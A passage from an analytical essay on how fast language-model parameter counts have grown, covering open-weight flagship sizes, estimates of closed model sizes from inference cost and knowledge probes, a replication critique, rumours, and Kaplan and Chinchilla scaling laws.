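| Llama 3.3, December 2024 (70 billion, dense) | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 (671 billion total, 37 billion active) | 1.6 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

The calculated growth rate depends on the starting model. Total parameter counts have grown only about 11% a year if measured from Switch, and have shrunk by 0.12 orders of magnitude a year if measured from Alibaba's 10-trillion-parameter M6-10T. Measured from Llama 3.3, they have grown tenfold a year, slightly faster than the 2018 to 2022 trend.

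K3 has 5.2 times as many total parameters as PaLM but uses 5.2 times fewer for each token. A chart of total parameters would therefore show steady growth since 2022, while a chart of active parameters would show an equally steady decline.

The rate from Llama 3.3 is the most misleading because it starts at a low point and compares a dense model with a sparse one, so the change in design shows up as growth. The rates from Switch and M6-10T are also misleading because they compare models that were never among the most capable of their day with K3, which came close to the best closed models.

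The measured growth rate also depends on the end date. K3 set a record when it was released, and the largest disclosed size was still 2.8 trillion parameters in early December 2026. Extending the last row of the table to December lowers the growth in total parameters from 0.40 to 0.32 orders of magnitude a year.

A fairer comparison sets each developer's flagship against its own earlier one, with both of them sparse.

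| From | To | Years | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.3 | 2.4 times (0.28 per year) | 1.3 times (0.09 per year) |
| Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 | 1.0 | 2.8 times (0.44 per year) | 3.3 times (0.50 per year) |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral Large 4 | 0.8 | 1.5 times (0.20 per year) | 1.2 times (0.09 per year) |

By this measure, total parameters are growing by 0.2 to 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or roughly 1.6 to 2.8 times. Active parameters have grown much more slowly than total parameters at DeepSeek and Mistral, but faster at Moonshot. Growth has resumed, but it is far slower than the 1.6 orders of magnitude a year between GPT-1 and GPT-3. The sample is small, with only three developers, chosen because each had published two comparable flagship models.

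Companies have also kept releasing smaller models alongside their flagships. DeepSeek released V4-Pro together with V4-Flash, which has 284 billion total parameters and 13 billion active, both well below V3's counts. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Flash's base model beats the base model of V3.2, which is the same size as V3, on a wide range of benchmarks. A company's largest model can therefore grow while the model that many of its customers use gets smaller.

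### Whether growth is speeding up again

The record parameter count for open-weight models has risen only three times since 2024. Moonshot says its models held the record for nine of the twelve months before K3. This fits the dates, since K2 led from July 2025 until DeepSeek-V4-Pro arrived in late April 2026.

Parameter counts grew by 0.32 orders of magnitude a year from DeepSeek-V3 to K2, 0.26 from K2 to V4-Pro, and 1.1 from V4-Pro to K3. The last figure, like GPT-3's jump in 2020, covers only about three months, so it is weak evidence of a sharp acceleration.

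A better test is to split the period between DeepSeek-V3 and K3 in half. The midpoint is early October 2025, when the record was K2's one trillion parameters. Total parameters grew by 0.22 orders of magnitude a year in the first half and by 0.58 in the second, so growth was faster than exponential by the strict definition.

Including Behemoth, an unreleased model, reverses that result. The record at the midpoint is then about 2 trillion parameters, and the rates become 0.61 and 0.19, so growth slowed down. The result is therefore too sensitive to one model to support a forecast.

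The open-weight record can also jump because a company changes what it releases. The largest Qwen model with downloadable weights grew sixfold between February and August 2026, from 397 billion parameters to 2.4 trillion. Much of that increase came from Alibaba's decision to publish a model from its "Max" class. According to Qwen's model card, Qwen3.8 is the first open-weight release from that class, and Alibaba had already passed a trillion parameters with Qwen3-Max-Preview in September 2025, as Chang notes. The largest Qwen model, open or closed, therefore grew by a factor of at most 2.4 in about ten months, or no more than 0.44 orders of magnitude a year.

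### The missing leaders

The biggest weakness of this evidence is that it leaves out the most capable models. Moonshot itself wrote that K3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither company has published its model's parameter count. Chang says only that Anthropic's top models are "estimated to have trillions of parameters".

The sizes of closed models may also have followed a different path. A company that shares its weights has to consider whether others can store and run the model, while one that runs the model only on its own machines can choose a size to suit them. The decline in 2023 and 2024 may have been deeper or shallower among closed models, and the later rise may have started earlier. Disclosed sizes set a lower limit on the size of the largest language model, but they can't establish how fast the leading models have grown.

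## Estimating the sizes that developers keep secret

Outsiders estimate the size of a closed model in two main ways. They can work out how large a model the developer could afford to run at the speed and price it offers, or they can test how many questions about obscure facts the model answers correctly. Both methods can be far off. For GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, two analyses of the same kind of factual test gave 9.7 trillion and 1.5 trillion parameters.

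### Speed, price and memory bandwidth

To produce a token, the chips running a model have to read all its active parameters from memory. With few users, this takes longer than the arithmetic, so the speed depends on memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chips can read per second:

$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{active parameters} \times \text{bytes per parameter}}$$

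The dense model Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, which fill 405 gigabytes at 8 bits (one byte) each. Nvidia's H200 chip reads about 4.8 terabytes a second, so a server with eight of them reads about 38.4 terabytes a second and needs at least 10.5 milliseconds to read all the parameters once. It must do this for each token, so a user can get at most about 95 tokens a second.

If each chip costs $3 an hour, the server costs $24 an hour, and serving one user at a time costs about $70 per million tokens. But the server can use each reading of the parameters for many requests at once. With a batch of 64 requests, the cost falls to about $1.10 per million tokens, and each user still gets nearly the same speed. The savings stop at a batch of roughly 200, where arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Real servers are slower, because they also have to read each conversation's stored context and pass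 data between chips.

Outsiders can estimate an unknown size by running the calculation backwards. A model that delivers 100 tokens a second on this server can have at most 384 billion active parameters at 8 bits each. If the developer has quantized the parameters to 4 bits each, storing them less precisely, the limit is 768 billion. Using twice as many chips doubles the limit again, and speculative decoding can make a model run faster than this calculation allows. Outsiders usually don't know any of these details, the batch size or the developer's profit margin.

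Speed is also much better evidence of a model's active parameters than of its total. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. A model with the same number of active parameters but the active share of Mixtral 8x7B, about 28%, would have a total of only 134 billion.

Total size has some effect on cost, because different requests use different experts. If Kimi K3 chose its 16 experts at random from the 896 in each layer, a batch of 64 requests would use about 68% of those experts, and a batch of 256 about 99%. The server then reads almost the whole model at every step, but each read serves many users.

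### GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, used this kind of reasoning in December 2024 to estimate the sizes of two leading closed models. He started from GPT-4, which reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters. If that figure is right, OpenAI's largest model grew about tenfold between GPT-3 and GPT-4. That is 0.36 orders of magnitude a year, compared with 1.6 a year between GPT-1 and GPT-3.

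| Model | Tokens per second for each user | Price per million output tokens | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | not given | $60 | 1.8 trillion (reported) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | up to 55 | $30 | no estimate |
| GPT-4o | 100 to 150 | $10 | about 200 billion (Erdil) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 | about 400 billion (Erdil) |

Erdil used an internal Epoch AI cost model to calculate how fast and how cheaply H200 chips could serve GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it. Based on GPT-4o's speed and price, he estimated that it was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or 200 billion parameters, but warned that this figure could easily be off by a factor of two.

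The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet depends more on guesswork about profit. Erdil reckoned that a very well-optimized system might have been able to serve even the original GPT-4 at Sonnet's speed and price, but at no profit. He assumed that Anthropic charged well above cost, so he inferred that Sonnet had to be considerably smaller than GPT-4. He also considered that Sonnet barely slowed down with 100,000 tokens of context.

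Both estimates depend on the reported figure for GPT-4. If GPT-4 really had 1.2 trillion parameters, an eighth of that would be 150 billion. Erdil's calculation also scaled down all of GPT-4 by the same factor. If GPT-4o used a smaller share of its parameters for each token, it could have had a much larger total at the same speed. The factor of two probably understates the uncertainty about total parameters.

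The direction of the change is more certain. OpenAI's price per output token fell sixfold from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and GPT-4o ran about two to three times as fast as GPT-4 Turbo. Better chips and software, rather than smaller models, could explain some of this, but the best open-weight models shrank over the same period. Erdil attributed the shrinkage mostly to demand for cheap inference and to better ways of training small models.

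Price is a less reliable clue when a company has no close competitor. In 2026 Anthropic charged $125 per million output tokens for Claude Mythos Preview, five times its price for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos may have had several times as many active parameters, but a shortage of chips or a higher profit margin could also have raised the price.

### Measuring how much a model knows

A language model can't calculate the year a particular college opened the way it can calculate a sum, so it has to store that fact in its parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) cites experiments suggesting that language models store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. If so, the number of obscure facts a model can recall puts a lower limit on its parameter count.

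Li, the chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, wrote 1,400 factual questions with the help of AI and public databases and sorted them into seven tiers of obscurity. One easy question asks who composed the ballet *Giselle*. A harder one asks when National Pingtung University of Education was founded, and many of the hardest ask for a little-known computer scientist's field and a paper, institution or co-author.

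Six reference models of increasing size determined the tiers. A question went into the third tier, for example, if the third model answered it correctly and the second did not. The seventh tier held the questions that all six got wrong.

In the first version of the study, from April 2026, a correct answer earned one point, a refusal none and a wrong answer minus one. Li averaged the points within each tier and then across tiers. He fitted a line to the scores of 89 open-weight models, which ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. With $A$ for the score and $N$ for total parameters in billions, the line was

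$$A = 0.147 \log_{10} N + 0.132.$$

Solving for $N$ turns a closed model's score into an estimate of its size:

$$N = 10^{(A - 0.132)/0.147}.$$

A score of 0.718 gives 9.7 trillion parameters, the first published estimate for GPT-5.5. The estimate grows exponentially with the score, so raising the score by 0.01 makes the estimate 17% larger. The estimated size is also six times that of the largest model used to fit the line, so the estimate requires extrapolating far beyond the data.

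### The replication

In *Sanity-checking “Incompressible Knowledge Probes”*, Benjamin and Lawrence (2026) reran Li's code and found two serious problems. One was that Li's paper said a tier's score could fall below zero, but the code replaced every negative tier score with zero. This mainly helped small models, which guess more often when they don't know the answer. Removing the floor lowered the scores of models with fewer than a billion parameters from about 0.05 to −0.39, and those of models above 500 billion from 0.57 to 0.51.

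The floor therefore made the fitted line too flat, so a model that scores slightly above the largest open models is estimated to be much larger than they are. Each extra 0.01 of score adds about 17% to the estimated size with the floor and about 9% without it.

The other problem was flawed questions. Benjamin and Lawrence flagged 131 of the 1,400 (9.4%) as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about researchers, who often shared a name with someone else. For a question about which country Cape Simpson is in, the only accepted answer was Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica also have a Cape Simpson. Most of the flawed questions were hard ones, which matter most for telling large models apart.

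Correcting both problems gave very different sizes for the largest models:

| Model | Known size | Li's first estimate | Corrected estimate | 90% interval after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 589 billion | 564 billion | 99 billion to 3.2 trillion |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.04 trillion | 3.1 trillion | 680 billion | 119 billion to 3.9 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | secret | 4.0 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 199 billion to 6.5 trillion |
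| GPT-5 | secret | 4.1 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 233 billion to 7.6 trillion |
| GPT-5.5 | secret | 9.7 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 256 billion to 8.3 trillion |

The first version estimated Kimi K2.5 at three times its actual size, which suggests that it also overestimated other large models. But Kimi K2.5 is an imperfect check because it was one of the six reference models, and its role in sorting the questions inflated its score. The corrected estimate for Kimi K2.5 is about a third too low.

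Benjamin and Lawrence took the gap between the estimates as a sign that the method was unreliable, and did not present 1.5 trillion as GPT-5.5's true size. When they removed the floor, the line also fit the open models less well, with R² falling from 0.917 to 0.815. One commenter objected that any scoring formula is arbitrary, so it was unclear why the version without a floor should count as more correct.

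Li accepted much of the criticism and posted the results of other scoring choices in reply. These are some of them:

| Points for a wrong answer | Floor at zero | Models used for the line | R² | Estimate for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | makes no difference | all open models | 0.908 | 7.6 trillion |
| −0.5 | yes | all open models | 0.920 | 8.3 trillion |
| −0.5 | no | all open models | 0.878 | 3.1 trillion |
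| −1 | yes | all open models | 0.917 | 8.8 trillion |
| −1 | no | all open models | 0.784 | 1.9 trillion |
| 0 | makes no difference | mixtures of experts only | 0.673 | 10.4 trillion |

(The 8.8 trillion is for GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning. The headline figure of 9.7 trillion was for the version with it.)

Li concluded that "no single point estimate is honest". Versions that fit the open models about equally well can give sizes that differ by a factor of nearly three, so choosing the best fit doesn't solve the problem. Benjamin and Lawrence also tried a penalty of a quarter of a point. It fitted the open models better than any version in the table, with an R² of 0.925, but the sizes it gave for closed models seemed too low to them. Rejecting a version for that reason means relying on a prior guess about the sizes that the test was supposed to measure.

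The replication supported the basic idea more than the estimates. Larger open models still answered more questions about obscure facts correctly, and newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. Total parameters also predicted a mixture-of-experts model's score better than active parameters did, although by less than Li's R² values suggested.

### Li's revised estimates

In the revised paper, Li drops the penalty for wrong answers, so the floor no longer matters. Li also leaves out 89 flawed questions, fits the line to 93 open models and gives a 90% band for each closed model, although the paper still gives a central value with each band.

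| Model | Central value | 90% band |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion | 0.7 to 6.9 trillion |
| GPT-5 | 2.0 trillion | 0.6 to 6.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 738 billion | 231 billion to 2.4 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 236 billion | 74 to 753 billion |

The top of each band is about ten times the bottom, and even that range is too narrow for the largest models. Li points out that the open models above a trillion parameters came in only two sizes, about 1 trillion and 1.6 trillion. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max could now extend the line to 2.8 trillion.

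Refusals cause a separate error because, when wrong answers carry no penalty, a model that declines to answer gets the same score as one that guesses wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the fifth-tier questions, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused only 15%. Their overall scores were 51.1% and 72.6%, which on the revised line would make the older model about 22 times larger. Li therefore treats the estimates for models that often refuse as lower limits. The estimate of 236 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.8 is two thirds lower than the estimate for the previous Opus, but this is almost certainly not evidence that Anthropic shrank the model that much.

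Training can distort the size estimate even for models whose size is public. Nvidia's Nemotron-70B scored like a model with 490 billion parameters, while Meta's Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion, scored like one with 18 billion. These were among the largest errors. When Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the actual size and 86% were within a factor of three.

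Older OpenAI models allow a rough comparison with Erdil's method. Li reports scores of 68.6% for GPT-4 and 65.4% for GPT-4o, which correspond to about 620 billion and 390 billion parameters on the revised line. GPT-4's reported size of 1.8 trillion parameters is barely inside the 90% band. The GPT-4o figure is nearly twice Erdil's estimate, but the difference is within the error of both methods.

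The estimates of the ratio between the two models are harder to reconcile. Erdil put GPT-4o at an eighth of GPT-4's size, while Li's scores imply more than 60%. GPT-4o may have used a smaller share of its parameters for each token than GPT-4, so it could have been much cheaper to run while keeping more of the total parameters that store facts. A smaller GPT-4o could also have learned more facts through longer or better training. It's unclear from the scores which explanation is right, but they make the decline in total size after GPT-4 less certain than the decline in price.

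Estimates of a closed model's size can rarely be checked against a disclosed figure, but Alan D. Thompson, who keeps a table of model sizes, reports one case. In July 2025 he estimated that xAI's Grok-3 had about 3 trillion parameters, and he reports that xAI later disclosed a matching figure. Li's revised central estimate for Grok-3 is 2.1 trillion, with a range of 0.6 to 6.6 trillion that includes the disclosed size. However, Thompson chose the example himself, and one success doesn't show how often such estimates are right. If the disclosure is accurate, Grok-3 was already slightly larger in early 2025 than Kimi K3 was in July 2026.

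### Leaks and rumours

Rumours before the release of GPT-6, codenamed Astra, gave it 10 trillion parameters. A Chinese article from 10 August, 凤凰网's *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* (2026), relied on posts on X. It put the coming model's scale at "about 10T", but compared it with an earlier model of about 4 trillion *tokens*. Someone may have confused the amount of training text with the number of parameters.

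By the end of the month, the same number was attributed to another model. 凤凰网's *ChatGPT新模型Bel被曝预训练完成，参数高达10万亿* (2026) reported a rumour that OpenAI had just finished pretraining Bel, a 10-trillion-parameter model meant to follow GPT-6. The two articles, by the same author, also disagree about a model called Doug. The earlier one says Doug is not GPT-6, and the later one says it is the base model for GPT-6.

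Estimates for Anthropic's Claude Mythos are no better supported. 钛媒体's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*, published on 11 August 2026, gives nearly 8 trillion parameters for Mythos 5 and 3 to 5 trillion for GPT-5.6, without showing where the numbers came from. The article also once attributes Mythos to OpenAI and repeats the mistaken figure of 3.5 trillion for Qwen3.8. AInauten's *Anthropic Claude Mythos AI World’s Newest Obsession a 10-Trillion Parameter* traced another rumour, that Mythos has 10 trillion parameters, to the website Geeky Gadgets and found no announcement or technical paper from Anthropic to support it.

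Models of this size would be affordable, so cost alone can't disprove the rumours. 钛媒体 considered a model with 10 trillion total parameters, 1 trillion of them active, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. At six operations per active parameter for each token, training takes 9 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over four times the estimate for GPT-4. 钛媒体 calculated that 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips could do this in about a month, for $100–200 million in rent.

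Li's test can't settle the matter either. 钛媒体 describes Claude Fable 5 as a restricted version of Mythos 5. If the two share parameters, Li's band of 1.1 to 11.2 trillion for Fable 5 also applies to Mythos, but it includes both rumoured sizes and sizes below GPT-4's. The rumours show that a 10-trillion-parameter model is possible, but are too poorly sourced to use as data points in a growth curve.

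### A plateau or rapid growth

Estimates of GPT-5.5's size differ so much that whether leading models have grown since 2023 depends on which estimate is used. The next table shows growth since GPT-4 in March 2023, using the reported 1.8 trillion parameters, and since GPT-4o in May 2024, using Erdil's estimate of 200 billion.

| Estimate for GPT-5.5 | Total parameters | Orders of magnitude per year since GPT-4 | Orders of magnitude per year since GPT-4o |
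|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected by Benjamin and Lawrence | 1.5 trillion | −0.03 | 0.45 |
| Li's revised central value | 4.7 trillion | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| Li's first version | 9.7 trillion | 0.24 | 0.87 |

If GPT-5.5 has 1.5 trillion parameters, it is slightly smaller than GPT-4, and OpenAI's models shrank and then grew again, with no net growth in three years. If it has 9.7 trillion, it is more than five times GPT-4's size, and growth since GPT-4o has been almost as fast as the 0.9 orders of magnitude a year that Villalobos and colleagues measured for 2018 to 2022.

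Growth would speed up after 2024 under all three estimates for GPT-5.5, but only because model sizes fell and then rose. This recovery is weak evidence about whether the growth rate will keep rising.

The table also mixes methods, which can create apparent growth or hide real growth. Using Li's revised line for both GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 gives a 7.6-fold increase, or 0.28 orders of magnitude a year, about twice the rate in the middle row. Estimating both sizes from the same test cancels some errors, but not those caused by differences in refusals and training. The result still depends on how the test is scored. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released about eight months apart, Li's revised estimates imply growth of about 2.4 times, while those of Benjamin and Lawrence imply only 1.1 times.

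## What scaling-law experiments say about the best size for a training budget

The sizes of closed models are too uncertain to show how fast they have grown. Another approach is to work out what size a developer should choose for a fixed amount of training compute. The developer can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of text, and the lowest loss is somewhere in between. If the best size changes predictably with the compute budget, growth in parameters can be estimated from growth in budgets.

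Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 1.39 for 25%. The model's loss, also known as log-perplexity, is the average of these token losses over a long text.

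### The 2020 experiments

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, leaving out embeddings, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. When data and training time were plentiful, the loss $L$ followed a power law in the number of parameters $N$:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

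Doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5%, and this held over six orders of magnitude in model size. Loss also followed a power law in the amount of text, with an exponent of 0.095, and in training compute, with an exponent of 0.050.

Larger models also learned more from each token. The best use of a budget was therefore to train a very large model and stop long before it had finished improving. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.73, and the amount of text only as compute to the power 0.27. With ten times the compute, the best model would be 5.4 times larger and trained on 1.9 times as much text. With a billion times the compute, it would be nearly four million times larger but trained on only about 270 times as much text.

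Developers' choices were consistent with this advice. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 per parameter. Microsoft and Nvidia trained Megatron-Turing on 270 billion tokens, about half a token per parameter.

### Chinchilla

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind came to a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best size in three ways:

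- They trained each size for several different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
- They fixed nine compute budgets and trained a range of sizes on each. The loss traced a valley, with models that were too small on one side and models that had seen too little text on the other. The bottom of the valley gave the best size.
- They fitted a formula for the loss to all the runs and calculated the best size from it.

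The exponents for model size were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. Parameters and training text should therefore grow at about the same rate, each by roughly 3.2 times when compute grows tenfold.

DeepMind then tested this with a large model. Its earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. With about the same compute, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla beat Gopher on most of the benchmarks DeepMind tried.

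### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann's team blamed the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually reduce it gradually towards the end of training, which lowers the loss. Kaplan and colleagues mostly used one schedule of 250,000 steps, or about 131 billion tokens. Loss measured partway through such a run is too high because the learning rate has not yet fallen, so training on less text looks worse than it is.

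Later work found that other causes mattered more than the lowering of the learning rate. In 2024, Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced the disagreement and removed it by correcting three other things. One was the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises from zero. In the 2020 experiments it lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 10 million parameters needs only 200 million tokens, so its best stopping point would fall well inside the warm-up. The long warm-up made the best models at small budgets look smaller than they were, which steepened the line relating best size to budget. The other two corrections concerned the compute used by the network's last layer and the tuning of the training settings for each size.

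In the same year, Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song traced much of the gap to leaving embeddings out of the parameter count, combined with the small scale of the 2020 models. Embeddings make up a larger share of small models, so a count without them rises faster than the true total. These explanations all indicate that the exponent of 0.73 came largely from how the team trained small models and counted their parameters, and that 0.5 is the better guide for large ones.

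### The loss formula

DeepMind's formula has one term for each way in which a model can fall short:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict language perfectly. The other terms are the extra loss from having too few parameters and too little text.

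In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from a chart in the paper and found that the published constants did not fit that data. The fitting program had stopped too early. The published margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs.

| Constant | Published in 2022 | Corrected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| $A$ | 406.4 | 482.0 |
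| $B$ | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| $\alpha$ | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| $\beta$ | 0.28 | 0.366 |

To find the best size, use the fact that a dense model's training compute $C$ is about $6ND$. Replacing $D$ with $C/6N$ leaves a formula in $N$ alone, and its lowest point is where

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad N \propto C^{\,\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

With the corrected constants, the exponent is 0.51. For Chinchilla's budget, they give a best size of 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, very close to the model DeepMind trained. The constants published in 2022 give about 32 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens, which contradicts the results of the team's other two methods.

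The formula also shows how much Gopher's large size hurt its performance. Its total loss was 2.00, compared with 1.97 for Chinchilla. Having too few parameters added only 0.050 to Gopher's loss, but having too little text added 0.132. For Chinchilla, the corresponding figures were 0.082 and 0.075.

The constants depend on the text and the training method. Before training Llama 3.1, Meta ran its own experiments and calculated that the best use of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations was to train a model with 402 billion parameters on 16.6 trillion tokens. DeepMind's corrected formula gives about 620 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens for the same budget. Meta's exponent for size was 0.47, which is close to DeepMind's, so the two results differ much more in the best size for this budget than in how fast the best size grows with the budget.

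### From compute growth to parameter growth

If compute $C$ grows by a factor of $g$ each year and the best size rises as $C^a$, the best size grows by a factor of $g^a$ each year. The next table applies this to Epoch AI's range of 4 to 5 times a year and to the growth in compute for notable language models between 2017 and 2024, which was 9.5 times a year, including catch-up.

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in best size, exponent 0.73 | Yearly growth in best size, exponent 0.5 |
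|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.8 times (0.44 orders of magnitude) | 2.0 times (0.30) |
| 4.5 times | 3.0 times (0.48) | 2.1 times (0.33) |
| 5 times | 3.2 times (0.51) | 2.2 times (0.35) |
| 9.5 times | 5.2 times (0.71) | 3.1 times (0.49) |

Every entry is a constant yearly factor, so every one describes plain exponential growth. In symbols, as long as $a$ stays the same,

$$\frac{d^2}{dt^2}\log N = a\,\frac{d^2}{dt^2}\log C,$$

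and size can grow faster than exponentially only if compute does. Epoch AI found no sign of this among the largest models, but its data end in May 2024, and the most recent stretch is poorly measured. From February 2022 the estimate is 4.4 times a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 11.8. With an exponent of 0.5, that is anything from 1.2 to 3.4 times a year in size.

Between GPT-1 and GPT-3, parameter counts grew by 1.6 orders of magnitude a year, far faster than any rate in the table. Under the 2020 law, compute would have had to grow about 150-fold a year to produce that increase. Language models must have been catching up both with the biggest budgets and with the best size for those budgets. GPT-3 then overshot that size. For its budget of about 3 × 10²³ operations, the corrected formula gives 52 billion parameters, less than a third of the number OpenAI used.

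The other way to get a rising growth rate is to change the rule for choosing a size, but each change shifts the size only once. DeepMind's change reduced it. Chinchilla used about the same compute as the earlier Gopher but was a quarter of the size. At 2.1 times a year, it takes almost two years of growth in compute to make up for a fourfold cut. This probably helps explain why the largest dense models stopped growing after 2022 while training budgets kept rising.

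Developers have since reduced model sizes for a given training budget again. According to *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), they now train frontier models on up to 100 times as many tokens per parameter as Chinchilla's rule calls for, to save on the cost of running them. For the same training budget, a model trained on 100 times as many tokens per parameter is a tenth of the size.

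Better training text could have the opposite effect. If it halved the constant $B$, so that the model learned more from each token, the best size for a given budget would rise 2.6 times, because the developer could spend less of the budget on tokens. A better network design that halved $A$ instead would reduce the best size by the same factor.

### Sparse models

The calculation so far assumes a dense model. For a mixture of experts, finding the best size means choosing both how many parameters to use for each token and how many to store.

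In 2022, Aidan Clark and colleagues at DeepMind found that the benefit of storing more parameters in extra experts shrank as the underlying model grew, and they extrapolated that it would vanish at around 900 billion parameters. However, they had trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens. In 2024, Jakub Krajewski and colleagues varied the length of training and split the experts into smaller pieces, and found instead that the advantage of sparse models over dense ones increased with scale.

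In 2025, Samira Abnar and colleagues at Apple studied how sparse a model should be. They held training compute fixed and varied both the total size and the share of parameters left idle. Sparser models reached a lower loss, and the best design had more total parameters and fewer active ones. The best share of idle parameters also rose with model size. On reading comprehension, however, sparser models did worse than denser ones with the same loss, perhaps because such tasks need more computation per token.

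Before building Kimi K2, Moonshot AI compared models that store 8, 16, 32 or 48 experts for every one they use. To reach the same loss, the model with a ratio of 8 needed 1.69 times as much compute as the model with a ratio of 48. The model with a ratio of 16 needed 1.39 times as much, and the one with 32 needed 1.15 times as much. Each doubling of the stored experts saved roughly a fifth of the compute. That is a modest saving for nearly twice the memory, but it didn't shrink over the range tested. K2 has a ratio of 48, and K3 has a ratio of 56.

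Total parameter counts can outgrow compute if the ratio of total to active parameters rises fast enough. Suppose compute grows 4.5-fold a year and active parameters follow Chinchilla's rule, growing 2.1-fold. If the ratio also doubled every year, total parameters would grow 4.2-fold, nearly as fast as compute. If it tripled, they would grow 6.4-fold, faster than compute. But if the ratio rises as a fixed power of compute, total parameters also follow a power of compute, with a larger exponent, so they still grow exponentially as long as compute does.

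Open-weight models don't show such a steady rise. Since their one-time move to sparse designs, the share of their parameters that is active has had no clear trend. K3 has more experts to choose from than K2, but its ratio of total to active parameters is slightly lower because the parts that every token passes through also grew. Growth between successive flagships was 0.2 to 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. This is close to the 0.30 to 0.35 that Chinchilla's rule gives for a model of constant sparsity, but with three developers the match could easily be a coincidence.

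### An end of returns near a trillion parameters

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their own laws would eventually contradict each other. They predicted that loss would fall as compute to the power 0.050. But the best amount of training text grew only as compute to the power 0.27, so under their law for text alone, loss could fall only as compute to the power of about 0.026 (0.27 × 0.095). A model can't do better than its text permits, so the laws had to fail by the point where the two curves crossed.

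The team put the crossing at about 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and 10⁴ petaflop-days of compute, and warned that each number could be off by a factor of ten either way. They conjectured that a model of this size might have extracted all the reliable information in natural text. In that case, larger models would learn nothing more from it, and there would be no reason to grow them beyond about a trillion parameters.

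The crossing point in compute is about 8.6 × 10²³ operations, less than three times GPT-3's budget. GPT-4 used over twenty times the crossing point, by Epoch AI's estimate. Models kept improving, and developers found that the 2020 recipe used too little text. The laws broke down for that reason, not because text had run out of information.

The conjecture about parameters is harder to test because no developer has published a dense language model with a trillion parameters, and K3 exceeds a trillion only in total parameters. In the corrected loss formula, the gains from adding parameters shrink but don't stop at this size. Going from 100 billion to a trillion parameters lowers the penalty for size from 0.072 to 0.032, and going to 10 trillion lowers it to 0.015. Whether the second reduction is worth ten times the parameters depends on what it does for users and what it costs, neither of which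 is in the formula.

### The supply of text

The amount of text in the world is a better-founded limit. At 20 tokens per parameter, a dense model with 10 trillion parameters needs 200 trillion tokens. Training it would take 1.2 × 10²⁸ operations, about 600 times the estimate for GPT-4. If training compute has kept growing by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since GPT-4, it will reach that level in 2027.

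| Training compute (operations) | Best dense size, corrected formula | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 52 billion | 1 trillion |
| 2 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | 450 billion | 7.5 trillion |
| 10²⁷ | 3.3 trillion | 50 trillion |
| 10²⁸ | 11 trillion | 155 trillion |

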